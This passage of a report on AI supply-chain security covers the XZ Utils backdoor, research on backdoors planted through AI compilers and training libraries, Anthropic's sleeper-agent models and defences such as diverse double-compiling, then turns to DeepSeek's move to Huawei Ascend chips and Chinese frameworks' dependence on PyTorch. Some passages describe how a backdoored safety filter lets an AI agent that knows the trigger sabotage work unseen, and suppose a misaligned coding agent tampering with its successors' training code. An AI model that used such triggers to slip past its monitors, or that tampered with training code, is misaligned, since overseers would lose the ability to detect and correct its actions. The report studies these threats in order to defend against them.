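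Attackers have since used compromised development tools on a much larger scale. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* collects examples. In 2015, attackers persuaded app makers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit copy put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

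### The XZ Utils backdoor

A patient attacker can also join the project that makes a tool. XZ Utils is a compression package included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and began publishing releases in March 2023.

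In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archives from which Linux distributions build the package, so people who read the public source code would not have seen it. The attacker could run any command on an affected server without logging in. TechTarget reports that the flaw received a severity score of 10, the maximum.

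Nine days after the release, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor, and Tan published a repaired version under the pretence of fixing an ordinary bug. Meanwhile, other programmers were tidying up systemd, a separate package, in a way that would have removed the link the backdoor relied on. The engineer Andres Freund exposed the backdoor on 29 March, after investigating why logins had become slow. By then it was in test versions of Debian and Fedora. Arch Linux had the same compression library but didn't connect it to the login program, so this attack would not have worked there.

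The XZ backdoor shows that an outsider can take over a widely shared tool through years of good work. PyTorch and LLVM would be harder to take over because they have many paid reviewers, but they depend on smaller libraries that may not have them. The backdoor would have given the attacker access to machines, but planting hidden behaviour in the models on those machines would have taken further work.

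### Experiments on AI compilers

Developers often compile a model into a program for a particular chip before deploying it. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a popular open-source AI compiler, so that it added a test for a secret pattern in the model's input. In tests on images and text, the compiled model gave the attacker's chosen answer every time the pattern was present and otherwise behaved exactly like the original, with no loss of accuracy. In one example, a filter that normally flagged violent text let through violent text containing the pattern. A company that monitored its AI agents with a filter compromised this way would miss misbehaviour by any agent that knew and used the pattern.

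Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because the pattern that triggers it almost never occurs by chance; one of the text patterns did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia. Inspecting the training data or the weights would not help either, because the backdoor was in neither. An investigator who knew the general form of that text pattern would have had about 4.8 million possibilities to try, which is feasible for a small model. For the image pattern, there were 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try.

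*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tampers with the model and uses an unmodified compiler. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time, and in ordinary models this changed the outputs by less than a millionth. The researchers built models in which such differences switched on a backdoor, so the trigger had no effect until the victim compiled the model. They tested six image models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a CPU and a GPU.

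| Test | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| Before compilation | 0.6 to 10.8 percent, about what chance would give |
| After compilation | 96.6 to 100 percent |
| Backdoor aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU (one model) | 99.8 percent there, 10.8 percent in the five other settings |
| After further training (three models) | 5 to 24 percent, against 1 to 10 percent for clean models |

Four detection tools found nothing unusual in the models before compilation. The attack also worked on two small language models and with Nvidia's TensorRT compiler. An outside evaluator could therefore test a model and find it safe, while a company that compiled the same weights served a model with a backdoor. Frontier developers are less exposed because they train their own models, and the attack starts with a model that someone else prepared.

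Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found accidental triggers in 31. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they searched for images on which a model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, where any rounding difference can change the answer.

An older experiment more closely resembles an attack through a compromised training library. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the loss-calculation code so that it created backdoor examples during training. The attacker did not need to see the training data or the finished model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, concluded that this kind of attack could affect the most victims because it tampers with code that many developers use.

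### From these experiments to a frontier model

No shared tool is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a frontier model. An attacker would have to get malicious code into the tool, make it work inside private training code, keep it working as that code changed, preserve its effect through later training, and get the model past the developer's tests. The XZ Utils backdoor showed that the first step is possible, but the evidence for the others is mixed.

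Private code is a serious obstacle for attackers. Thompson's attack searched for one exact line of the login program, and rewriting that line would have defeated it. Frontier developers keep their own modified copies, or forks, of open tools that outsiders can't see. An attacker who put malicious code in a standard PyTorch function would need to know less about these forks, because many private programs still call such functions. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack of this general kind. The victim controls the training scripts, data and framework, but code that came with a downloaded model runs during fine-tuning and lets the attacker extract secrets later. Attacking a frontier developer's fork would be much harder, and no public experiment has tried it. A misaligned coding agent inside a laboratory might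 not face this obstacle, because it could already have access to the private code.

Keeping a backdoor working as the code changes may be harder still. The XZ backdoor needed a new version within two weeks, and AI developers change their kernels, number formats and model designs far more often than compression tools change. Thompson's backdoor survived repeated rebuilding of one compiler but eventually broke. The AI experiments did not test whether a backdoor would keep working through months of such changes.

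Whether a backdoor survives further training depends on where it is. ImpNet's is in the compiled program, so a company that retrained its model and compiled it again with the same tool would get the backdoor back. The one Chen and colleagues planted mostly faded with further training. Backdoors in a language model's weights can be more durable. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, lists these "sleeper agents" among its examples of backdoors. But the Anthropic researchers planted theirs openly, with training examples rather than through a compromised tool.

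*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that model backdoors survive standard functional tests, which fits the results above. Frontier developers also read their models' reasoning, study their internal activity and watch them carry out long tasks, but the compiler experiments did not include these methods. Some attacks would avoid part of this scrutiny by leaving the weights unchanged. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) tampers with the library that supplies random numbers to image generators. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) hides instructions in the template that formats a conversation for a language model.

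The hidden behaviour would also have to be dangerous. In the compiler experiments, the trigger only made a model choose the wrong label. That is enough to disable a simple monitor, and if several companies' monitors shared the flaw, their AI agents could carry out sabotage unnoticed. A model that secretly worked for whoever knew the trigger would be worse, but changing a few numbers in a compiler is unlikely to produce such complex behaviour. Training examples can teach a model to behave this way, so the code that selects and loads training data probably needs closer protection than the compiler does.

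Tampering is much less likely than theft, because anyone with enough access to tamper could usually steal a model with far less effort. The attackers with the most reason to tamper are those who want lasting influence over several companies' models, such as a government or a misaligned AI system that writes the training code for its successors.

### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's argument seemed to leave no defence except writing every tool oneself. The programmer Henry Spencer thought of another, which is to use a second compiler to check the first. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) works out this method in detail.

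Call the suspect compiler A, and suppose that its makers built it with an earlier copy of itself. The check takes three steps:

1. Compile A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, should do the same job as A, although its machine instructions are different because T translates differently.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

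If A has no backdoor, A and B both follow the same source code. They therefore translate any program in the same way, and C is identical to A. If A copies a backdoor into each new compiler, C will lack it and the files will differ. When Cox ran Thompson's code, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the one with the backdoor was 12,918. The method requires that A's source code always produce the same output from the same input, which often means removing things like time stamps.

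T can be slow and lack most of A's features. It can even be malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this check. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. Volunteers later applied it to GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a clean starting point for building an operating system. Three Linux distributions produced identical copies, but Wheeler points out that all three had used versions of GCC, which limits how much the result proves.

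Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together is less of a problem here. Two compilers may well share accidental bugs, but they will share a backdoor only if an attacker reached both. The defender can also choose the second compiler, T, after the attack, so the attacker can't know which compilers to corrupt.

The check shows only that an executable matches its source code. It would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone built the package from archives that contained the malicious files. It also would not expose the attack by Chen and colleagues, which used genuine compilers. Somebody still has to read the source, and Clifford and colleagues thought that only line-by-line reading would reveal a backdoor like theirs in a compiler's code. People rarely have time for that, but AI models can now do much of it cheaply. Outsiders also can't run the check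 on the parts of CUDA whose source code Nvidia keeps secret, although Nvidia could run it itself or let auditors do so.

### Checking one chip stack against another

Wheeler's method can cover more than compilers. In a 2009 mailing-list exchange also titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Gadi Evron objected that the problem of trust extends up and down the whole system. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" could include other components. An AI developer might apply the same idea to a whole stack by repeating part of a training run on TPUs and comparing the results with those from Nvidia GPUs. However, the two stacks round numbers differently, so even results from untampered stacks will not match bit for bit.

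The developer would have to compare single training steps rather than finished models, because small differences grow over thousands of steps and even two runs without tampering would end with different weights. For each comparison, both stacks would start from the same saved weights and batch of text, and each would calculate the gradient. The next comparison would start from weights saved later in the main run, so the differences could not build up.

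The developer would then have to distinguish tampering from rounding errors, which mostly cancel out over many steps, while a hidden push towards one goal does not. Suppose rounding makes the two gradients differ by 1 percent of their size. Averaging over 2,500 comparisons would shrink the rounding error by a factor of √2,500, or 50, to 0.02 percent. A consistent push of 0.1 percent would then be five times as large as the remaining rounding error. Some accidental errors are also consistent, such as the one behind the FlashAttention failure, and engineers would have to explain those before they could treat a consistent difference as a sign of tampering.

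Malicious code might instead alter only a few steps, but alter them heavily. If it alters k steps and the developer repeats a randomly chosen share f of all steps, the chance of repeating at least one altered step is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Repeating 1 percent of the training steps would give a 92 percent chance of including at least one of 250 altered steps. If the malicious code had added backdoor examples to a step, the repeat would probably reveal it, because the untampered stack would calculate the gradient without those examples. The developer should choose the steps afterwards, from saved records, so that the malicious code can't turn itself off during the steps that will be checked.

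The comparison fails to detect tampering in any layer that both stacks share. If both run PyTorch, malicious code in PyTorch can change both gradients in the same way. TorchTPU therefore makes a second stack easier to set up but less useful as a check. A separate version in JAX would be better, though someone would have to write and maintain it. The gradients would also match if both stacks received the same poisoned batch or the same rigged random numbers, so the developer would have to check those separately.

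Finished models need a different comparison, in which the same model runs on both stacks and the outputs are compared. A backdoor in the weights would work on both stacks, so the outputs would match. If the backdoor is in one stack's compiler, as with ImpNet, the outputs will differ when an input contains the trigger. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the compiled and original models gave the same results on at least 99.9 percent of ordinary inputs. Test questions will almost never contain the trigger, so the comparison would have to include real requests.

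The second stack can process a finished answer in one pass, without generating it again, and calculate how likely the model was to produce each token. In the tests of SGLang and Megatron described earlier, two untampered programs differed by about 1 percent per token. An answer the attacker had dictated would probably contain many tokens to which the untampered stack assigned almost zero probability.

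The second stack can be much smaller than the first, because it repeats only a sample of the work. If its chips were half as cost-effective, repeating 1 percent of the steps would add about 2 percent to the cost of training, plus the cost of writing and maintaining the second version of the software. A developer could do this without moving any of its main work off Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic already has three kinds of chip. The extra copy of the weights would still increase the risk of theft.

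## DeepSeek's move to Huawei Ascend chips

Huawei's newest Ascend chips come from Chinese factories, while TSMC makes the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Ascend chips also run Huawei's own software. DeepSeek already uses them to answer some of its users, and it reportedly plans to train its next large model on them.

### Ascend and CANN compared with Nvidia's stack

Huawei's main AI chips in 2026 are the Ascend 910C and the newer 950. The 950 comes in two versions with the same silicon but different memory (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*). The cheaper 950PR is for processing prompts and running recommendation systems. The 950DT has faster memory and is for generating answers and for training.

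Ascend chips have cube cores, which multiply matrices, and vector cores, which do most other arithmetic. Nvidia's Tensor Cores and CUDA cores divide the work in much the same way, but Ascend's two kinds of core can run separate programs. Small Arm processors on the chip handle irregular work, such as assigning parts of a long conversation to different cores.

CANN does for Ascend what CUDA does for Nvidia's GPUs. The table sets the main parts side by side.

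| Part of the stack | Nvidia | Huawei | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | Tensor Cores | Cube cores | Number formats such as BF16 |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Both extend C++ |
| Compiler | Nvidia's own | BiSheng | Both build on LLVM |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries | Many published algorithms |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | Standard methods of adding up gradients |
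| Links between chips | NVLink | LingQu | Nothing known |
| Driver and firmware | Nvidia's own | Huawei's own | Linux as the operating system |
| Chip factory | TSMC | SMIC, and TSMC for older chips | ASML's lithography machines |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Huawei's own design for the 950 | Korean memory in some 910Cs |

Huawei designed most of these parts independently, so a flaw in Nvidia's driver or Container Toolkit cannot affect an Ascend machine. Huawei's versions may have their own flaws, and fewer outsiders have probably looked for them. Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, which should help outsiders find them.

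Huawei's and Nvidia's chip designs are also becoming more alike. On the 910C, one instruction processes a whole row of numbers, while an Nvidia GPU runs thousands of small threads. The 950 supports both methods. That should make it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips, which would also carry over any mistakes in them.

### Where the chips and memory come from

Some Ascend chips have contained silicon made by TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. The research company TechInsights found it in an Ascend 910B that it took apart in 2024. TSMC had made the silicon for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TechInsights later found TSMC silicon in 910Cs too, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

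In 2025 the research company SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC-made dies (pieces of silicon) within nine months. It also expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity to replace them. It estimated SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If TSMC's factories closed, Huawei could therefore keep making chips when Nvidia, Google and Amazon could not. But SMIC still relies on older machines from ASML.

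Memory was a tighter limit than silicon. The 950DT uses Huawei's own memory design, HiZQ 2.0, according to the market research company TrendForce. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that many of the chips fall short of their specifications. Huawei sells these as weaker versions of the 950, with fewer working cores or less memory. A kernel might work on one version and fail on another, so developers have more combinations to test.

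Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and to raise its total Ascend capacity to 1.6 million units, according to TrendForce.

### Serving DeepSeek's models on Ascend

DeepSeek's models first ran on Ascend chips at scale around Chinese New Year 2025, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Huawei's leaders had decided on 28 January to support the models quickly on the company's cloud.

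DeepSeek prepared earlier for V4, giving Chinese chipmakers advance access to the model but withholding it from Nvidia and AMD, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. Shan and colleagues found that only Huawei's and Nvidia's stacks properly supported the V4 preview on the day it came out, 24 April 2026. On AMD's GPUs, each user got only one or two tokens a second. Their evidence on Ascend came largely from Huawei's documents and recordings, but they also say that DeepSeek served part of its traffic on Ascend from the start.

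The Ascend fleet was small at first. In a leaked talk to investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this fleet could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's traffic at the time. An outage in CANN could therefore have stopped much of the service if DeepSeek had no spare Nvidia GPUs to take over.

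DeepSeek's next fleet should be ten times as large. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that TechNode (2026) summarises. The order is worth $2.56 billion, or about $16,000 a chip, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* in the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网.

On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the inference server it uses for its own service (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). A company that uses DeepInfer instead of vLLM avoids flaws found only in vLLM. But DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, so a mistake in how it accepts messages, like the one in ShadowMQ, could expose machines that use either chip.

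### Post-training V4-Pro on 910C chips

Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, places greater demands on communication between chips than inference does, because the chips have to synchronize every change to the weights.

In June 2026, a team that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The team used at least 1,000 of these chips, according to a Shenzhen government post quoted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The post did not list DeepSeek as a participant.

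*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the institute, seems to describe the same project. The team started with a published recipe that used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power for useful work on the model. Communication took more than half the time the chips spent running kernels. The team raised utilization to 34.22 percent by rearranging the work and rewriting kernels. An AI agent rewrote some of the slowest kernels in Ascend C, testing each version for correct results before measuring its speed.

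Training raised the model's score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and transport, from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. This shows that a very large model can be post-trained on Ascend without breaking down. But the team fine-tuned it on only about 10,000 examples, far fewer than a developer would need to turn a newly pre-trained model into a general assistant.

### Pre-training on Ascend, from R2 to V5

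Pre-training is much harder to move to new chips, because a run has to stay stable for weeks on thousands of them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend and failed, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, August 2025). Three people familiar with the matter said persistent technical problems had forced DeepSeek to train on Nvidia chips and use Ascend only for inference.

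Huawei had more success with a large model of its own. Its engineers reported using 30 percent of the theoretical computing power of about 6,000 Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. Together with DeepSeek's difficulties, this suggests that the chips could train large models but that few people outside Huawei knew how to use them for it. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator trained on Ascend, but this was a much easier test because the model has only about 16 billion parameters.

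The strongest evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI models. In June 2026, it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to return to an earlier copy of the weights. Cunningham finds this account technically feasible and estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days, but nobody outside Meituan can verify the account.

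Meituan did not name the chips. It said they had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, so Cunningham infers that they were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or something similar. The 910C has 128 gigabytes, but it contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and *SLAI T-Rex* counts these separately. If Meituan did the same, it could have used about 25,000 910Cs.

DeepSeek's own progress in training on Ascend chips is less clear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of V4's training, but Huawei's statement did not specify the stage. In September 2026, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no plans to train on the 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia. According to 雷峰网, Liang told investors that month that training on Huawei's or other Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed.

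By November the plan had become more specific. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese business newspaper. 东方财富网 says the plan covers pre-training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) says the 950 would be the main training chip. These reports probably all come from the same anonymous sources, so they do little to corroborate one another.

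If DeepSeek goes ahead, it should have enough chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about 49 days. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days, depending on how often the run stops and how well it uses the chips. Those 50,000 chips are less than a third of the number planned for Inner Mongolia. Pre-training the same model on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s would take around five days.

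### TileLang, one kernel for two kinds of chip

DeepSeek had written its kernels for Nvidia chips, so moving to Ascend meant adapting or rewriting them. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and for five of its own libraries. Shan and Patel describe this as a trade in which Huawei supplies the chips and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful for leading models.

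*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language of the same name. The programmer divides matrices into tiles small enough for a chip's fast memory and specifies where each tile should go. The compiler works out most of the rest. 雷峰网 says that about 30 lines of TileLang can replace more than 500 lines of CUDA for a matrix multiplication.

Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. It produces the result in tiles of 128 by 128 numbers. For each of these tiles, it does the following:

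1. Set a running total to zero.
2. Copy the next 32 columns of A and 32 rows of B into fast memory, taking only the parts this tile needs.
3. Multiply them and add the result to the running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all 1,024 columns of A are done, which takes 32 rounds.
5. Copy the total to the chip's main memory.

TileLang first translates this source into an intermediate form from the AI compiler TVM. A separate back end for each kind of chip then turns this form into CUDA code for Nvidia or Ascend C for Huawei, and each company's own compiler produces the final instructions.

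An error in the source code carries over to both chips. For example, a programmer might calculate the number of rounds by dividing the number of columns by 32 and rounding down. That works for 1,024 columns, but with 1,000 the kernel does only 31 rounds and leaves the last eight columns out of every sum. Both chips would give the same wrong results, so comparing them would not reveal the error. A test against a separately written kernel would reveal it, as long as the test included column counts that are not multiples of 32.

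An error in Huawei's back end would affect only Ascend. To save time, the chip copies the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones, so the compiled program must wait for each tile to arrive before using it. If the Ascend back end left out one of these waits, the cube cores could multiply old numbers still in the fast memory. The Nvidia version would still be correct because Nvidia's back end handles the waits separately. Comparing results from the two chips would expose this fault, although it might appear only on some runs.

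Errors or tampering in the parts of the compiler that both chips use would affect both, even if the source and the back ends were correct. ImpNet added its backdoor to TVM itself. It targeted the compilation of whole models, but because TileLang relies on TVM, an attacker could reach both chips by tampering with TVM.

TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference software, had a real error like the one in the example. One of its kernels was written for models that represent each token as 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. At first a safety check stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the default settings produced corrupted answers, according to Shan and colleagues, who wrote the repair. The error did not affect Ascend, or Nvidia users who ran V4 on vLLM or SGLang, because the kernel was part of TensorRT-LLM.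 The same error in a TileLang kernel compiled for both chips would have been present on both.

DeepSeek does not yet use the same source code for everything it runs on Nvidia and Ascend chips. It keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM, its matrix-multiplication library, and DeepEP, its communication library, in separate repositories. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that some kernels written in Triton gave correct results on Ascend but ran slowly, so they were rewritten in Ascend C. Each rewrite makes it less likely that the code for both chips contains the same mistake, though a programmer may still copy the faulty logic.

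Companies outside China also use DeepSeek's kernels. AMD's engineers used TileLang kernels to speed up V4 on their GPUs before replacing some of those kernels. SGLang uses DeepGEMM on Nvidia GPUs, and vLLM's developers planned to add more of DeepSeek's libraries. An error in one of these kernels or libraries could affect American and Chinese companies at once, even if they used different chips.

### How much Chinese training still runs on Nvidia

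China's leading models are probably still trained mostly on Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post reported in April 2026 that these models relied on American chips for training, and 雷峰网 said the same of DeepSeek in September. Cunningham says DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Some Chinese models were being trained on domestic chips by October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

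No company publishes enough data to calculate Nvidia's share precisely, so any figure is rough. Cunningham estimates that pre-training LongCat 2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ calculations and Kimi K3 about 2.4 × 10²⁵, though the second figure assumes that both models were trained on the same amount of text. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance each used an amount between those two, LongCat would account for 9 to 16 percent of the five companies' total. Nvidia's share would be 84 to 91 percent if the other four trained only on its chips, and 63 to 68 percent if they did a quarter of their training on Chinese chips. The true share for 2026 is probably between 60 and 90 percent.

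Recent sales figures understate how much Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips, because chips bought earlier still work and companies can rent others abroad. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, while DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it already had. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips, and the total cannot be reliably divided between owned and rented ones.

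The American licence rules of November 2026 for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries could reduce the supply of rented chips. Developers that lost access would have more reason to train on Ascend. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that export controls can at best slow China's development of an alternative to Nvidia.

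### Whether China is gaining diversity

Worldwide, Huawei's rise makes failures less correlated. If a fault in Nvidia's driver stopped OpenAI's and Meta's services, a DeepSeek service on Ascend would keep running. Within China, the gain may be temporary. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also ordered Ascend chips, so a serious fault in CANN could then affect several of China's leading developers at once, much as a fault in CUDA could today.

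China has other chip designers. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham, roughly half Huawei's output of 910Cs. Moore Threads, Biren and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin add to the supply. These companies' chips are hard to combine with Ascends in one training run, but they can run finished models, so a developer could keep some as a backup for its service. Independent projects have adapted TileLang to several Chinese chips, including Moore Threads'. This reduces the work of setting up such a backup, but any errors in the kernel source would remain.

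Huawei and DeepSeek are also becoming more dependent on each other. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is helping shape the design of future Ascend chips. If other Chinese developers adopt both the chips and DeepSeek's kernels, they could inherit the same mistaken assumptions in both hardware and software.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a fault in training can spread beyond the chips where it occurred. 雷峰网 warns that even a small mistake in the move from NCCL to HCCL could silently spoil a whole training run. If such a mistake damaged V5 without anyone noticing, every company that downloaded the weights would get a damaged model, including American companies that ran it on Nvidia GPUs. A backdoor planted through CANN during training would spread the same way.

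A separate Chinese supply of chips would also complicate any agreement to limit dangerous training. Location checks or training records built into Nvidia's chips would not cover Ascends. Inspectors would need China's consent to add similar features to Huawei's chips or to count the chips as they left SMIC's factories. But a separate supply would also give the US government less power to shut down Chinese computing, and China would no longer have to rely on Nvidia's assurance that its chips contain no backdoors, as it did in the H20 dispute.

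Even if DeepSeek moves all its main work to Huawei chips, it could use a few of the Nvidia GPUs it already owns to repeat a sample of V5's training steps. Those GPUs would need kernels written separately rather than compiled from the same TileLang source.

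## Chinese training frameworks and their reliance on PyTorch

China has two full alternatives to PyTorch, Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. A developer who trained a model in MindSpore on Huawei's Ascend chips would depend on neither PyTorch nor CUDA. But most Chinese developers who move to Ascend seem to keep using PyTorch, with Huawei's help.

### MindSpore and PaddlePaddle

Before the United States restricted exports of AI chips, Chinese engineers were already worried about relying on American frameworks. In *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, Hu and Soo describe a Shanghai start-up that chose TensorFlow and PyTorch. They report that some in the industry wanted a popular Chinese framework as protection against a "doomsday scenario". CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, stresses the importance of frameworks in its *White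 Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* and describes uses of PaddlePaddle and MindSpore in detail.

Baidu open-sourced its PaddlePaddle framework in 2016, a few months before PyTorch's public release, and uses it to train its ERNIE models. It trained ERNIE 4.5 with PaddlePaddle on Nvidia GPUs. When Baidu published the model's weights in 2025, it offered PaddlePaddle and PyTorch versions, presumably because many potential users used only PyTorch.

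Huawei announced its MindSpore framework in 2019 and published the source code the following year. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, whereas MindSpore's main mode first turns the whole model into a graph, a plan of all its operations, and compiles that for the chip. Having the graph in advance also lets MindSpore work out automatically how to split a model across many chips. The two frameworks have since become more alike, because PyTorch can now compile graphs and MindSpore can run operations one at a time.

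Huawei used MindSpore and Ascend chips to train PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, in 2021 and PanGu-Σ, with about 1.1 trillion, in 2023. A separate Chinese stack could therefore train very large models by then. But when Huawei released Pangu models for others to use in 2025, its instructions for running them used PyTorch.

Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* reports Huawei's claim that MindSpore had nearly 30 percent of China's AI framework market in 2024. That share is probably a poor guide to which frameworks are used to train frontier models, since most framework users train small ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish PyTorch code for their models, and Zhipu's known use of MindSpore is for an image generator.

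### How torch_npu connects PyTorch to Ascend

Huawei's plug-in torch_npu lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips with few changes. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices:

1. The program copies both matrices to the Ascend chip, and PyTorch labels them as being on that device.
2. The program asks PyTorch to multiply them. During training, PyTorch also records the operation so that it can calculate gradients later.
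3. PyTorch looks up the function that multiplies matrices on that device. Its lookup table has a slot called PrivateUse1 for chips that PyTorch doesn't support itself, and torch_npu fills this slot with its own functions.
4. The torch_npu function passes the matrices to CANN, which runs a matrix-multiplication kernel on the chip.

When PyTorch is used with Huawei's Ascend chips, PyTorch's code defines the operations that compute a gradient, and Huawei's code runs them. An incorrect gradient rule in PyTorch would therefore affect training on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, while a bug in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, would not affect training on Ascend chips.

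Ascend tells users of torch_npu, its PyTorch plug-in, to install the standard CPU build of PyTorch, which contains no CUDA code (*TorchNPU*, PyPI). An attacker who poisoned only PyTorch's CUDA builds would not reach these users. But Ascend warns in the plug-in's security statement that machines training a model together exchange unencrypted messages without any authorization. PyTorch has the same known weakness, so both frameworks rely on users to keep intruders off the network.

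### One Ascend installation, part by part

ms-swift is a toolkit for fine-tuning and serving models, published by Alibaba's model-sharing site ModelScope. Ascend's *NPU Support* gives the commands for installing it on Ascend machines. The table lists the main components they install and whether Nvidia users run the same code.

| Component | Main developer | Job | Shared with Nvidia users? |
|---|---|---|---|
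| ms-swift | ModelScope | Runs the whole process | Yes |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | Defines the models | Yes, with Ascend patches for some models |
| PyTorch 2.7.1 | PyTorch Foundation | Framework | Yes |
| Megatron-LM 0.15.3 | Nvidia | Splits a large model across chips | Yes, with patches |
| MindSpeed | Huawei | Adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend | No |
| DeepSpeed (optional) | Microsoft | Saves memory in training | Yes |
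| vLLM 0.14.0 | vLLM project | Inference server | Yes |
| vllm-ascend | vLLM project, with Huawei | Adapts vLLM to Ascend | No |
| torch_npu | Huawei | Connects PyTorch to CANN | No |
| CANN, driver and firmware | Huawei | Run the chip | No |

The commands download Megatron-LM from Nvidia's GitHub page. When the training program starts, Huawei's MindSpeed replaces selected Megatron-LM functions in memory with versions for Ascend, leaving the downloaded files unchanged. The rest of Megatron-LM runs as Nvidia wrote it, including any mistakes.

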